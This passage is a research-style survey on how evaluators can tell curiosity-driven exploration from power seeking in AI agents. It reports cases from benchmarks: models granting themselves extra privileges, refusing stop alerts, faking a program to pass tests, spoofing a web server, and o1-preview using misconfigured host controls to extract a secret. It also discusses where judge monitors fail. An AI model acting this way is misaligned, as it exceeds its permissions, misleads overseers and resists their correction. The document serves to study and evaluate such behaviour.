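*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards a model for writing something that it finds surprising itself. The curiosity score B is the average, over the words in the response, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each word. The method scales B by a factor α and limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward r:

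total reward = r + the smaller of (α × B) and (|r| ÷ κ)

With κ = 4, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn a bonus of at most 0.25 for being unusual. If wrong answers score zero, they get no bonus, however surprising they are. The cap is meant to keep the curiosity bonus from dominating the total reward.

Most of these bonuses reward variety in a model's solutions during training, although *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* also applies its bonus when a trained model generates answers. Rewarding varied solutions is different from rewarding an agent for finding out what is on a server. Such training may leave an agent with a habit of trying unusual approaches, but an evaluator who wants to attribute the actions in a log to curiosity needs evidence of that habit beyond the developer's use of an exploration bonus.

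### Game players that avoid dying and collect keys

Curiosity is easier to isolate in agents without a task reward. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents did not receive the score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the game's aim. In Breakout, for example, an agent that got a point for every moment it stayed alive would score well without being curious.

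The agents avoided dying anyway. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on. Running out of lives restores the original wall, so staying alive let the agents keep seeing new patterns.

Curious agents using Pathak and colleagues' type of features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange their games so that seeking novelty leads players forward. The result therefore doesn't show that curiosity generally leads to success. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than a random player, because curiosity had little to do with the score or because the agent explored badly.

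The agents' self-preservation also depended on what happened after death. Burda and colleagues write that a curious agent should avoid death "only if it is boring". If dying had led to a new level, the same agents would have had a reason to die, unlike an agent that wanted to keep its influence over the game.

Curiosity also led agents to acquire things. When Burda and colleagues used random network distillation to train agents on Montezuma's Revenge without rewarding the game's score, the agents picked up keys and opened doors because they couldn't enter some new rooms otherwise. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An observer could accurately describe this as gaining resources and access. But the agents had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it was familiar, so their scores didn't stay consistently high.

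Agents that received both the score and the bonus were also poor at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To reach the final room, a player has to leave two easier doors shut and keep two keys for the end. The agents rarely did this, which Burda and colleagues attribute to the method's inability to explore over long periods. A curious agent that planned further ahead might hoard keys to open more rooms later, so an agent's use of keys may not show whether it is curious or seeking power.

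Curious agents also took risks that brought no points. After collecting all the rewards they could get reliably, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed interesting because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. This behaviour would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain or keep power.

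### Ideal knowledge seekers

Game agents plan badly, so some of their behavior may reflect poor planning rather than curiosity. Theorists avoid this problem by studying agents with unlimited computing power. The standard example is AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes a relative of AIXI that has no reward and aims only to explore its world optimally.

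Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give such an agent this utility function:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total weight it originally gave to the environments consistent with h. Utility rises as observations rule environments out.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others, which seek reward, a fixed goal and correct predictions respectively. They first offer each agent a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own inputs. The reward seeker uses the box to give itself the maximum reward, and the predictor uses it to give itself a sequence it can easily predict. The knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General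 Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked in this way.

Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can alter the agent's code. The knowledge seeker has to protect its code because it must stay intelligent to keep choosing informative actions. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of self-preservation, and here it appears in an agent whose only goal is knowledge. An evaluator who saw the agent resist modification could not conclude that it valued power for its own sake.

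A knowledge-seeking agent still behaves differently from an agent rewarded only for surviving. If an action once caused the environment to briefly delete a survival agent's code, the agent might never try that action again, even if the danger had passed. A knowledge seeker gains nothing from staying intact unless it also learns. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally rather than proving it.

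An agent that seeks out improbable observations is drawn to noise. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) explains that seeking unpredictable observations and seeking information are equivalent when the possible environments are deterministic, but not when they contain randomness. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) demonstrated this by placing a source of random signals next to the starting point in a grid world. Two agents that sought unpredictability stopped exploring and watched the noise, while one that maximised information gain ignored it.

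Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) had already defined this improved agent in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. They show that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. This caution makes it harder to tell apart from an agent that is protecting its power.

### Explorers that destroy themselves

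Other agents explore so thoroughly that they come to harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up.

To meet this guarantee, an agent can never permanently stop testing an option. Suppose it has tried a sequence of actions a thousand times with poor results. Some possible environment would have looked the same so far but would give maximum reward forever after the next attempt. An agent that never made another attempt would fail in that environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.

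If each attempt at one of these actions has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or left without any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives near-maximal reward forever.

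This result doesn't apply to pure knowledge seekers, because they don't try to maximise reward. But two of the agents it does apply to, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts by maximising expected information gain. A pure knowledge seeker is probably better at avoiding traps, because it counts everything a trap would stop it from learning as a loss. It still needs some reason to suspect the trap is there.

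AIXI itself may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action, so a strong reason to gather information leads it to give up control for a while.

If an agent runs commands that could easily end its own session just to see what they do, this is some evidence against power seeking. Caution is much less informative, since an ideal knowledge seeker would also be cautious.

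### Information gain and empowerment

Empowerment gives a way to measure control in the same units as information. It treats the agent's actions as a signal sent into the world and measures how much of the signal could be recovered from what happens next. It is a channel capacity, the most information that a communication channel can carry. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, define it for sequences of actions. For a single action A and the state S′ that follows, it is:

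empowerment = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) assigns a probability to each action, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the resulting state reduces uncertainty about the action. An agent whose actions make no difference has an empowerment of 0 bits. One that can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit, and one that can choose between four has 2. Unlike information gain, which measures how much the agent learns about the world, empowerment measures how much the agent can affect it.

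Suppose a door has eight buttons, one of which opens it, and the agent must press exactly one. A note contains the code that identifies the right button. Before reading it, the agent considers all eight buttons equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Reading the note removes that uncertainty, so the information gain is 3 bits.

The change in empowerment depends on whose model of the door the evaluator uses. One button actually opens the door, and the other seven leave it closed. An agent that pressed the right button half the time would transmit 1 bit through the state of the door. Reading the note doesn't change how the buttons work, so empowerment computed from the true dynamics is 1 bit both before and after the agent reads it.

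Before reading the note, the agent believes each button has a 1/8 chance of opening the door. Under these beliefs, whether the door opens gives no information about which button the agent pressed, so its empowerment is 0. After reading the note, the agent can choose whether the door opens, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Whether reading the note counts as gaining power therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of measure. The main version of POWER does not count this gain, for the same reason that empowerment calculated from the true dynamics does not.

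Two other cases show that information and control can change independently:

| What the agent does | Information gain | Change in empowerment, true dynamics | Change in empowerment, agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads which of eight buttons opens the door | 3 bits | 0 | +1 bit |
| Reads which of eight colours the door used to be | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Reconnects a dead panel whose code it already knows | 0 | +1 bit | +1 bit |

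The two quantities also differ in size. With 1,024 buttons, the note would give 10 bits of information but still only 1 bit of empowerment, because the door is either open or closed.

The result for the agent's beliefs depends on what else it can do. If it could also leave the buttons alone, its empowerment before reading the note would be about 0.07 bits, because pressing any button would give the door a chance of opening. If it had to press eight times and the door stayed open once opened, trying every button would certainly open it, while pressing the same button eight times would have a 1/8 chance. Its empowerment without the note would then be 0.72 bits, so the note would add only 0.28. Information adds little power when guessing is easy, but a good password has far too many possibilities to try, so reading it adds almost the whole bit.

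The version based on beliefs seems better for judging a log because it counts reading a password as a gain, as the repaired version of POWER does. But an evaluator using it has to estimate the agent's beliefs from what the agent has already seen. Studies that fit empowerment to recorded behaviour have to make the same choice of model.

### The variational empowerment argument

Hayashi and Takahashi make the stronger claim that a drive to reduce uncertainty can itself produce power seeking, even when power brings no immediate reward. Their argument starts with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They give it an objective that includes a penalty for the distance between these predictions and the optimal policy.

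They then turn to a practical way of estimating empowerment. The exact value is usually too hard to compute, so researchers train an approximate model to guess the agent's actions from the states that follow. The estimate falls short of the true value by the model's error:

variational empowerment = empowerment − approximation error

Hayashi and Takahashi equate this error with Self-AIXI's penalty. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that an ideal learning agent maximises empowerment, and that the resulting search for control comes from curiosity as well as the pursuit of reward.

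The conclusion doesn't follow, because reducing the error improves the estimate without giving the agent more control. If an agent is in a sealed room where nothing it does has any effect, then once it has learned this perfectly, the error is zero and variational empowerment is at its maximum, which is also zero. To prefer a room with doors, the agent would have to choose where to go by how much empowerment each place offers, but the equation maximizes only over approximate models.

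The penalty isn't part of the original Self-AIXI either. Hayashi and Takahashi describe it as an established term, but they also explain that setting its weight to zero recovers the original objective. So even if the penalty did produce a drive for control, they would have added that drive themselves.

Hayashi and Takahashi also treat curiosity and empowerment as the same thing, but an agent that maximises information gain would value learning the door's former colour as much as learning the code, while one that maximises empowerment would ignore the colour. They illustrate their claim with an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. One has many possible actions and partial knowledge, and the other has fewer actions and less information. Because the regions differ in both respects, a preference for the first wouldn't show whether the agent wanted control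 or knowledge.

The paper reports no experiments and assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, can estimate empowerment, and assigns the true environment some probability from the start. Relaxing these assumptions would matter for real systems, but the argument has a gap even if they all hold.

Other work better supports Hayashi and Takahashi's practical warning that even an AI scientist driven only by curiosity might seek power. The Montezuma's Revenge agents took keys to reach new rooms, and Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker protects its code so that it can keep learning. In both cases control is an instrumental goal, so the agent should seek it only while it leads to something new. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn and should explore less often over time. If an agent keeps renewing its access to an unchanging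 database it has already read in full, curiosity about that database can't be the reason, though the agent may be curious about something else the access would help it reach.

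## Setting a task's minimum needs and labelling the log

Evaluators who test language-model agents usually start from the task, because many different goals could explain the same actions. They work out the least information, access and resources the agent needs for the assigned task, called the task minimum, and flag anything the agent does beyond it. An agent that stays within the minimum passes, even if the task gave it a lot of access.

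The minimum depends on what the evaluator assumes the agent knew. Suppose the fault on the billing server turns out to be a full disk. In hindsight, the repair needed one command to check the disk and another to clear it, so the password test in line 3 was unnecessary. But the agent didn't know about the disk when it ran the test. Given its beliefs then, the test raised its chance of a successful repair from 50% to 80%.

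In hindsight, almost any search looks excessive. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten files, an agent that opens them one at a time and stops when it finds the fault will read 5.5 files on average. A rule that allows only the file containing the fault would flag nine in ten of these searches. A fairer rule would allow any file that was worth opening given what the agent knew at the time. That rule would flag only an agent that kept opening files after finding the fault or opened files with no plausible connection to it.

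Some tasks can't be done by the intended means, which leaves the minimum undefined. In September 2024, OpenAI described testing its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a secret text from another program's container, an isolated environment on the same host machine, but the container had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left the host's container controls open. It used them to list the containers and tried to find out why the target container was broken. It then started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret.

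OpenAI called this benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected, but also wrote that it "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Both descriptions are reasonable. The model exceeded the minimum for the exercise as designed, because the intended solution did not require control of the host. But the exercise was faulty, and some such access was probably the only way to succeed. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether an agent in this position should improvise or stop and report the fault.

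### The SysAdmin benchmark

The SysAdmin benchmark, published in July 2026, applies the task minimum to routine computer administration. Azarm and colleagues gave a language model control of a sandboxed Linux machine and set it ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. At every turn, the model wrote a command, its thoughts, and whether it had finished. It had access to automated test results as it worked and to the names of all ten tasks from the start.

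The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without extra power, but where extra power might seem useful. One task is to make the machine's remote login service accept only cryptographic keys. A model that also adds its own key to the administrator's account gives itself a way back in. Another task is to create a user who can only read the system's logs. A model goes beyond the minimum if it also grants itself administrator rights that require no password.

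The benchmark divides power seeking into five dimensions: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Language models that label behaviour, called judges, scored each dimension. Azarm and colleagues also wrote a combined judge that assessed all five together, so that a single action would not count twice. The judges read the tested model's thoughts as well as its commands, so they had more evidence than a log of actions contains.

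Two changes to the instructions produced four conditions. One was a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The other was a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Seven models each did the ten tasks ten times in every condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The judge flagged 51 of them, or 1.82%. The published rates imply these counts:

| | No termination threat | Termination threat |
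|---|---|---|
| **No notice of review** | 14 of 700 (2.00%) | 7 of 700 (1.00%) |
| **Notice of review** | 15 of 700 (2.14%) | 15 of 700 (2.14%) |

The threat did not increase power seeking overall. With the threat, the number of flags fell from 14 to 7 when there was no notice of review and stayed the same when there was notice, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Experiments that test an agent's motive need larger effects or more runs than this.

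Two human reviewers examined all 51 flagged tasks and upheld 40. Azarm and colleagues then adjusted each model's rate for the judge's errors:

| Model | Tasks flagged, of 400 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.00% |

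Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates describe an earlier generation. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it flagged its own model most often, so there is no obvious sign that it was biased towards its own model.

As a positive control, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 more times with instructions to acquire additional privileges, expand its scope and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators agreed. The judge can therefore recognise power seeking when a model pursues it on instruction. The result is much weaker evidence that the judge would notice one unnecessary permission in an otherwise ordinary repair.

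### What counted as excess

SysAdmin's judges flag actions beyond what the task needs even when a model shows no intent to gain power, so the benchmark's power-seeking rates can include plain information gathering. Its common indicators of power seeking include "gathering unnecessary information", and it lists network reconnaissance and unnecessary data collection under resource acquisition. Flagging these actions makes sense for an operator who wants agents to keep to their tasks whatever their motives.

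Excess was hard to define. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that the judges face the same uncertainty as the models about what a task requires. Early judges flagged too much, so the researchers rewrote the judging instructions. The final judges let a model use administrator rights it did not need if doing so was standard practice. In these cases, they judged the model by what administrators normally do rather than by what the task needed. The researchers suggest counting such cases in future work to get an upper bound on power seeking.

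Some of the flagged behaviour came from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 24 of the 51 flags, and it sometimes treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them. In one run, it repaired a set of scripts as instructed, then analysed a web server's log and wrote a report nobody had asked for. In another, it finished summarising a log, then installed two programs for a data-processing job it had invented. The judge gave both runs the maximum score for environment modification. A mistaken belief about the assignment explains both runs better than a desire for control. The researchers left such cases in the totals and say the Gemini models would otherwise have scored lower.

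Flags were also more common on long tasks. The rate was 8.7% for tasks of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for tasks of five or fewer. But a longer task gives a model more opportunities to do something unnecessary, and by these figures the rate per turn was less than three times as high. Frustration could explain the remaining increase, but so could the extra searching that a difficult fault requires. The researchers report a clear link between task length and power seeking for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, but not for four of the other models.

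Other labels depended on the models' written thoughts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was under threat of termination and below the 70% threshold, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed. It wrote that it wanted to get above the threshold, and the judge labelled this self-preservation. An evaluator who saw only the commands would have seen an administrator fixing its own mistakes. In one case, the judge gave half the maximum score for the thought alone, noting that the model had not acted on it.

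Reading a test file can be ordinary information gathering, because engineers often read tests to find out what a program should do. In SysAdmin, it also made cheating possible. After failing to build a database program, GPT-5 mini read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the answers the tests expected. Grok 4 Fast ran 1,576 commands, none of which touched the test directory. It gave up early on difficult tasks and never completed more than 43% in any condition, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. A rule against opening test files would have stopped some cheating, but it would also have flagged models that read the tests and then did the work honestly.

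Azarm and colleagues call this kind of cheating specification gaming, meaning that a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, and count it separately from power seeking. The boundary between the two depends on a scoring rule that assigns each behaviour to a single category. In one run, GPT-5.2 could not retrieve a web page with the content a test required, so it set up a web server with a copy of the expected page and redirected the site's name to its own machine. This plainly modified the environment, but the judge scored it zero on that dimension because of the rule.

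The most consequential labelling decision was to leave refusals to stop out of the power-seeking rates. During some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task, with a verification code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of its runs. The benchmark's definition of power seeking includes resisting termination, but the researchers recorded the refusals as "resistance to goal modification" instead. Including them would probably have made both models' power-seeking rates several times higher.

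The refusals could reasonably be left out, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the alert looked like an attempt to trick it, and an administrator should not obey every message that claims authority. But the researchers excluded refusals that might have been caution while including actions by Gemini 2.5 Pro that they attributed to confusion. Estimates of how often these models sought power would differ considerably depending on which of these choices a reader accepted.

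### Correcting for the judge's errors

The reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 flags, so the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 78%. Azarm and colleagues corrected for false flags with a standard formula. It uses the judge's specificity, the share of harmless tasks that it leaves unflagged, and its sensitivity, the share of power-seeking tasks that it catches:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

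The judge wrongly flagged 11 of the 2,760 tasks that the researchers treated as harmless, a specificity of 99.6%. If its sensitivity was 100%, removing these false positives lowers the overall rate from 1.82% to 1.43%, or 40 out of 2,800.

The formula is less suitable for comparing models, because it assumes that the judge wrongly flags each of them equally often. It subtracts a little under half a percentage point from every rate above zero. This hardly changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate but cuts GPT-5 mini's by nearly two-thirds, from 0.75% to 0.28%. The reviewers had examined every flag, so subtracting each model's rejected flags would have been more accurate.

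The assumption of perfect sensitivity matters more. The reviewers agreed that all 51 unflagged tasks in a random sample were harmless. They then checked an unstated number of other unflagged tasks and again found no harmful ones. From this, the researchers concluded that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless.

A clean sample can't establish that. If a fraction m of the unflagged tasks contained power seeking, the chance that n random checks would find none of it is:

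(1 − m)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For the 51 checks that the researchers report, the bound is about 5.7%, or about 157 missed cases. That is almost four times as many as they confirmed, and would put the true rate at about 7%. With 100 clean checks, the bound falls to about 3%, or about 82 missed cases. Ruling out as many missed cases as confirmed ones would take about 200 clean checks in total.

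These are upper bounds, and the judge may have missed nothing. They assume that a reviewer would recognise power seeking on reading it, which is least likely when a model has hidden what it did. The 2,800 tasks came from only 280 conversations, each with the same ten tasks in the same order. Tasks from one conversation aren't independent, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 2,800 independent tasks.

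A judge's precision also depends on the base rate, or how common power seeking is in the tasks it reads. If power seeking were ten times rarer than in SysAdmin and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would raise four correct flags and still about 11 false ones in 2,800 tasks. Its precision would fall from 78% to about 26%. An operator who used the same judge on everyday work, where power seeking may well be rarer, should expect most of the judge's flags to be wrong.

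### Other labelling rules

Some evaluators set the minimum before the agent starts, which avoids the problem of hindsight. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of agents that choose over-privileged tools, gives a language model a task and a list of tools. The model rates whether each tool would complete the task fully, partially or not at all. If several tools would complete it fully, an evaluator can treat the one with the fewest permissions as the minimum and compare the agent's choice with it.

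This works well when each tool does one thing. But a tool that only provides information can rarely complete a task, so it would rate as partial at best. The evaluator still has to decide how much information gathering to allow. On a server, an agent may have a single tool that runs any command, so its permissions are the same whether it opens a manual or a password file.

Another approach is to name the suspicious action in advance. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) equates an agent's power with the set of actions available to it in its current state. Its PowerSeeking Bench has 112 prompts that test whether an agent seeks more power and then does something hazardous with it. The evaluator's instructions specify which tool call counts as power seeking. In the paper's main illustration, an agent logs in as an administrator to get more tools, then disables a firewall to keep its access. When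 the researchers withhold the firewall tool, the agent opens only the network ports it needs.

Evaluators will rarely disagree about whether a log contains a designated action, but whoever writes the test has already decided what that action means. In SysAdmin, Gemini 2.5 Pro also replaced a firewall's rules with a policy that accepted all traffic. It wrote that this was its best option for fixing a network fault without the proper tools, and Azarm and colleagues discuss the case under specification gaming. A similar action could therefore count as power seeking in one benchmark and as a bad repair in another.

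A third kind of rule sets the threshold by what the agent needs to survive. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town of language-model agents who work in factories and spend about one unit of cash a day to stay alive. A judge model, GPT-5, labels an action as power seeking if its main aim is control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. Attacking a neighbour counts as power seeking if the agent already has plenty of cash, but as self-preservation if the agent does it to avoid starving.

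This rule is much more lenient about exploration than SysAdmin is. Agents can pay one unit of cash to look for new residents, factories and events, and the definition does not count this alone as power seeking. The log also records how much cash each agent has, so an evaluator can check whether an attack was necessary for survival.

The definition still requires a judgement about the agent's main aim, which is difficult even in the paper's own examples. In its example of power seeking, an agent plans an attack because more cash "could bolster my influence and ensure survival". In its example of self-preservation, another plans an attack "to secure more cash to survive and increase my strength". Both agents give survival and greater power as reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked 30 labelled three-day stretches of the simulation by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an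 error rate of up to about 10%. They caution that the labels describe patterns of interaction and do not establish what the agents intended.

Security analysts have long labelled actions by their resemblance to attacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders have used, has entries for listing files and directories, finding passwords in files and logging in with valid accounts. Its categories describe what an attacker hopes to gain from each technique, so they are written as if there is an attacker. The catalogue helps analysts describe a log consistently, but an engineer who runs the same commands matches the same entries, so a match is not evidence of a hostile motive.

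These rules would flag different lines of the billing log:

| Rule | What it counts | Lines it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the task minimum (Azarm and colleagues) | Anything the task didn't need | 4, and perhaps part of 1 |
| Designated action (Wang and colleagues) | A tool call named in advance | 3, if the evaluator named database logins |
| Surplus over survival needs (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Actions aimed at control or resources beyond short-term survival | 4, if the evaluator thinks the agent kept the password for later influence |
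| Attack technique (MITRE ATT&CK) | Any match with a catalogued technique | 1, 2 and 3 |

The task minimum and the attack catalogue give nearly opposite results, so readers learn very little from a report that a rule flagged the log unless they know which rule it was.

### A model's usual exploration as a baseline

An evaluator could measure how much a model normally explores, instead of what a task needs, and flag runs that go well beyond the model's norm. This would avoid penalising an agent for a cautious or thorough working style.

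The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early work on power seeking that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 134 text adventure games with labels for choices that gain power or cause harm. It instead compares an agent's behaviour with that of a player who chooses at random. This works in a game, where every listed option moves the story forward. But random commands on a server would achieve almost nothing, so any competent administrator would seem to be seeking power by comparison.

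Researchers need consistent labels for agents' actions to measure a model's own habits. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten main types of action, two of which cover most information gathering. "Retrieval" means obtaining relevant information from sources such as local files or the web. "Grounding" means exchanging information with users, tools, other agents or the environment.

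Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied these labels to 27,803 runs by 80 models. They then tested whether the share of retrieval in a model's behaviour was a stable trait:

- **Within one type of task**, it was very stable. When the researchers split each model's runs in half at random, the averages of the two halves had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.
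- **Across types of task**, it was only weakly consistent. The average correlation was 0.31, so a model that retrieved a lot in one type of work was only slightly more likely to do so in another.
- **Between models**, it differed little. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the surrounding software, differences between models accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation. The rest was between runs of the same model.

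A baseline from software repair would therefore be a poor guide to how much the same model should explore when doing research. Even a baseline from the right type of task is more useful for predicting a model's average than for judging a single log. The 11% figure implies that models typically differ from each other only about a third as much as two runs of one model do. A run with unusually heavy retrieval may simply have involved a harder problem.

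Gao and colleagues compared two attempts by the same agent to repair software faults. In the first, the agent located the fault, patched it and checked the result in 10 turns. In the second, it hit two dead ends before finding the right file, and took 16 turns. Measured against the first run, the second would look like excessive exploration, although the agent was looking for a fault both times.

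The labels are also unreliable for individual steps. Zhao and colleagues compared their labelling model with a human on 56 steps. The human found retrieval in 11 of them and the model in five. Their agreement was 0.43 for retrieval and 0.11 for grounding, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors like these may average out over thousands of runs, but an evaluator can't rely on that when one disputed step decides the case.

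A larger problem is that the amount of exploration is the wrong thing to measure. Opening a manual and opening a password file both count as retrieval, so an agent could collect every password on a server without retrieving more than usual. A more useful baseline would record how often a particular model takes a particular action on a particular task. Suppose an evaluator ran the billing task 100 times and the model copied the password into its notes in 95 runs. Line 4 would then reflect a habit, perhaps learned in training. If the model copied it in only two runs, the evaluator would have reason to look for something unusual in those two. But a habit can also exceed the task's minimum needs, and this baseline would not flag a model that always keeps passwords.

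## Inferring the motive from the sequence of actions

A baseline can show that a run is unusual, but not why the agent acted as it did. To infer the motive, an evaluator can ask which goals would make the whole sequence of actions sensible. Inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this by trying to infer the reward function behind an agent's policy.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its observed policy afterwards. The policy is optimal for a reward function when, in every state and for every alternative action a:

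Q(s, observed action) ≥ Q(s, a)

This condition means that the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for one step. A reward function that gives every state the same reward always meets it, because every action then has the same value. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with an agent that has no preference between states.

Each Q is a weighted sum of the rewards of different states, so if two reward functions meet the condition, any weighted average of them does too. Suppose an agent's behaviour is optimal both for keeping the billing service running and for holding as many logins as possible. The same behaviour is then optimal for an agent that cares 90% about the service and 10% about logins, and for one with those weights reversed, so we can't learn the weights by observing the policy.

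Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what an agent does in any environment. Ambiguity matters to an evaluator when two goals would lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the evaluator watched the agent, but different behaviour somewhere else. If logging in to the database is the only way to repair the billing service, an agent that wants the repair and an agent that wants the login will run the same command.

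All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy, if only a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with human preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human. All of these descriptions fit a successful repair of the billing service:

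- a competent agent that wants the service to run
- an agent that wants nothing and would have issued the same commands whatever it wanted
- an agent that wants only to issue these particular commands
- an agent that wants the service to stay broken, but always picks the worst action for its own goal

Preferring the simplest description doesn't help identify the motive. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Descriptions in which the agent wants nothing, or wants only to issue these commands, are about as simple as any that fit. A realistic account of an agent's goals and biases takes more code. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last description, adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong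 and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the goal that behaviour alone can't supply.

Evaluators can reasonably assume that a language model trained to complete tasks is fairly competent at them, which rules out the explanation that the agent repaired the service by mistake. Choosing among the explanations that remain plausible is harder.

### False beliefs and errors

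Suppose the agent on the billing server also opens the payroll system's configuration, finds a login there and tests it. It may want access to payroll, or it may only want to repair the billing service and falsely believe that billing takes its customer list from payroll. In the second case, it tests the login because it has to check whether payroll is working, which is ordinary information gathering. An agent that is mistaken about what it needs to know therefore looks just like one that wants access. Gemini 2.5 Pro's invented data-processing job in SysAdmin was this kind of mistake.

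McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be described as if it were acting optimally on some beliefs towards some goal, though the description may be trivial. There are usually several such descriptions. Their framework represents the goal and the believed environment as a single object, because the two can't easily be separated. The ambiguity between beliefs and goals remains even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible input, and an evaluator with one log knows far less.

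Errors add a third explanation. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, analyse a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and noise reverses each choice with a known probability ε. If p is the probability that the other player meant to cooperate, then after a defection it becomes:

new p = p × ε ÷ (p × ε + (1 − p) × (1 − ε))

A defection is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if p, the observer's initial confidence in the player's good intentions, was above 1 − ε, where ε is the share of actions that go wrong. For example, suppose an observer starts out 98% confident. If 5% of actions go wrong, the observer should still be 72% confident after one defection. If only 1% go wrong, confidence should fall to 33%, which means the defection was probably deliberate.

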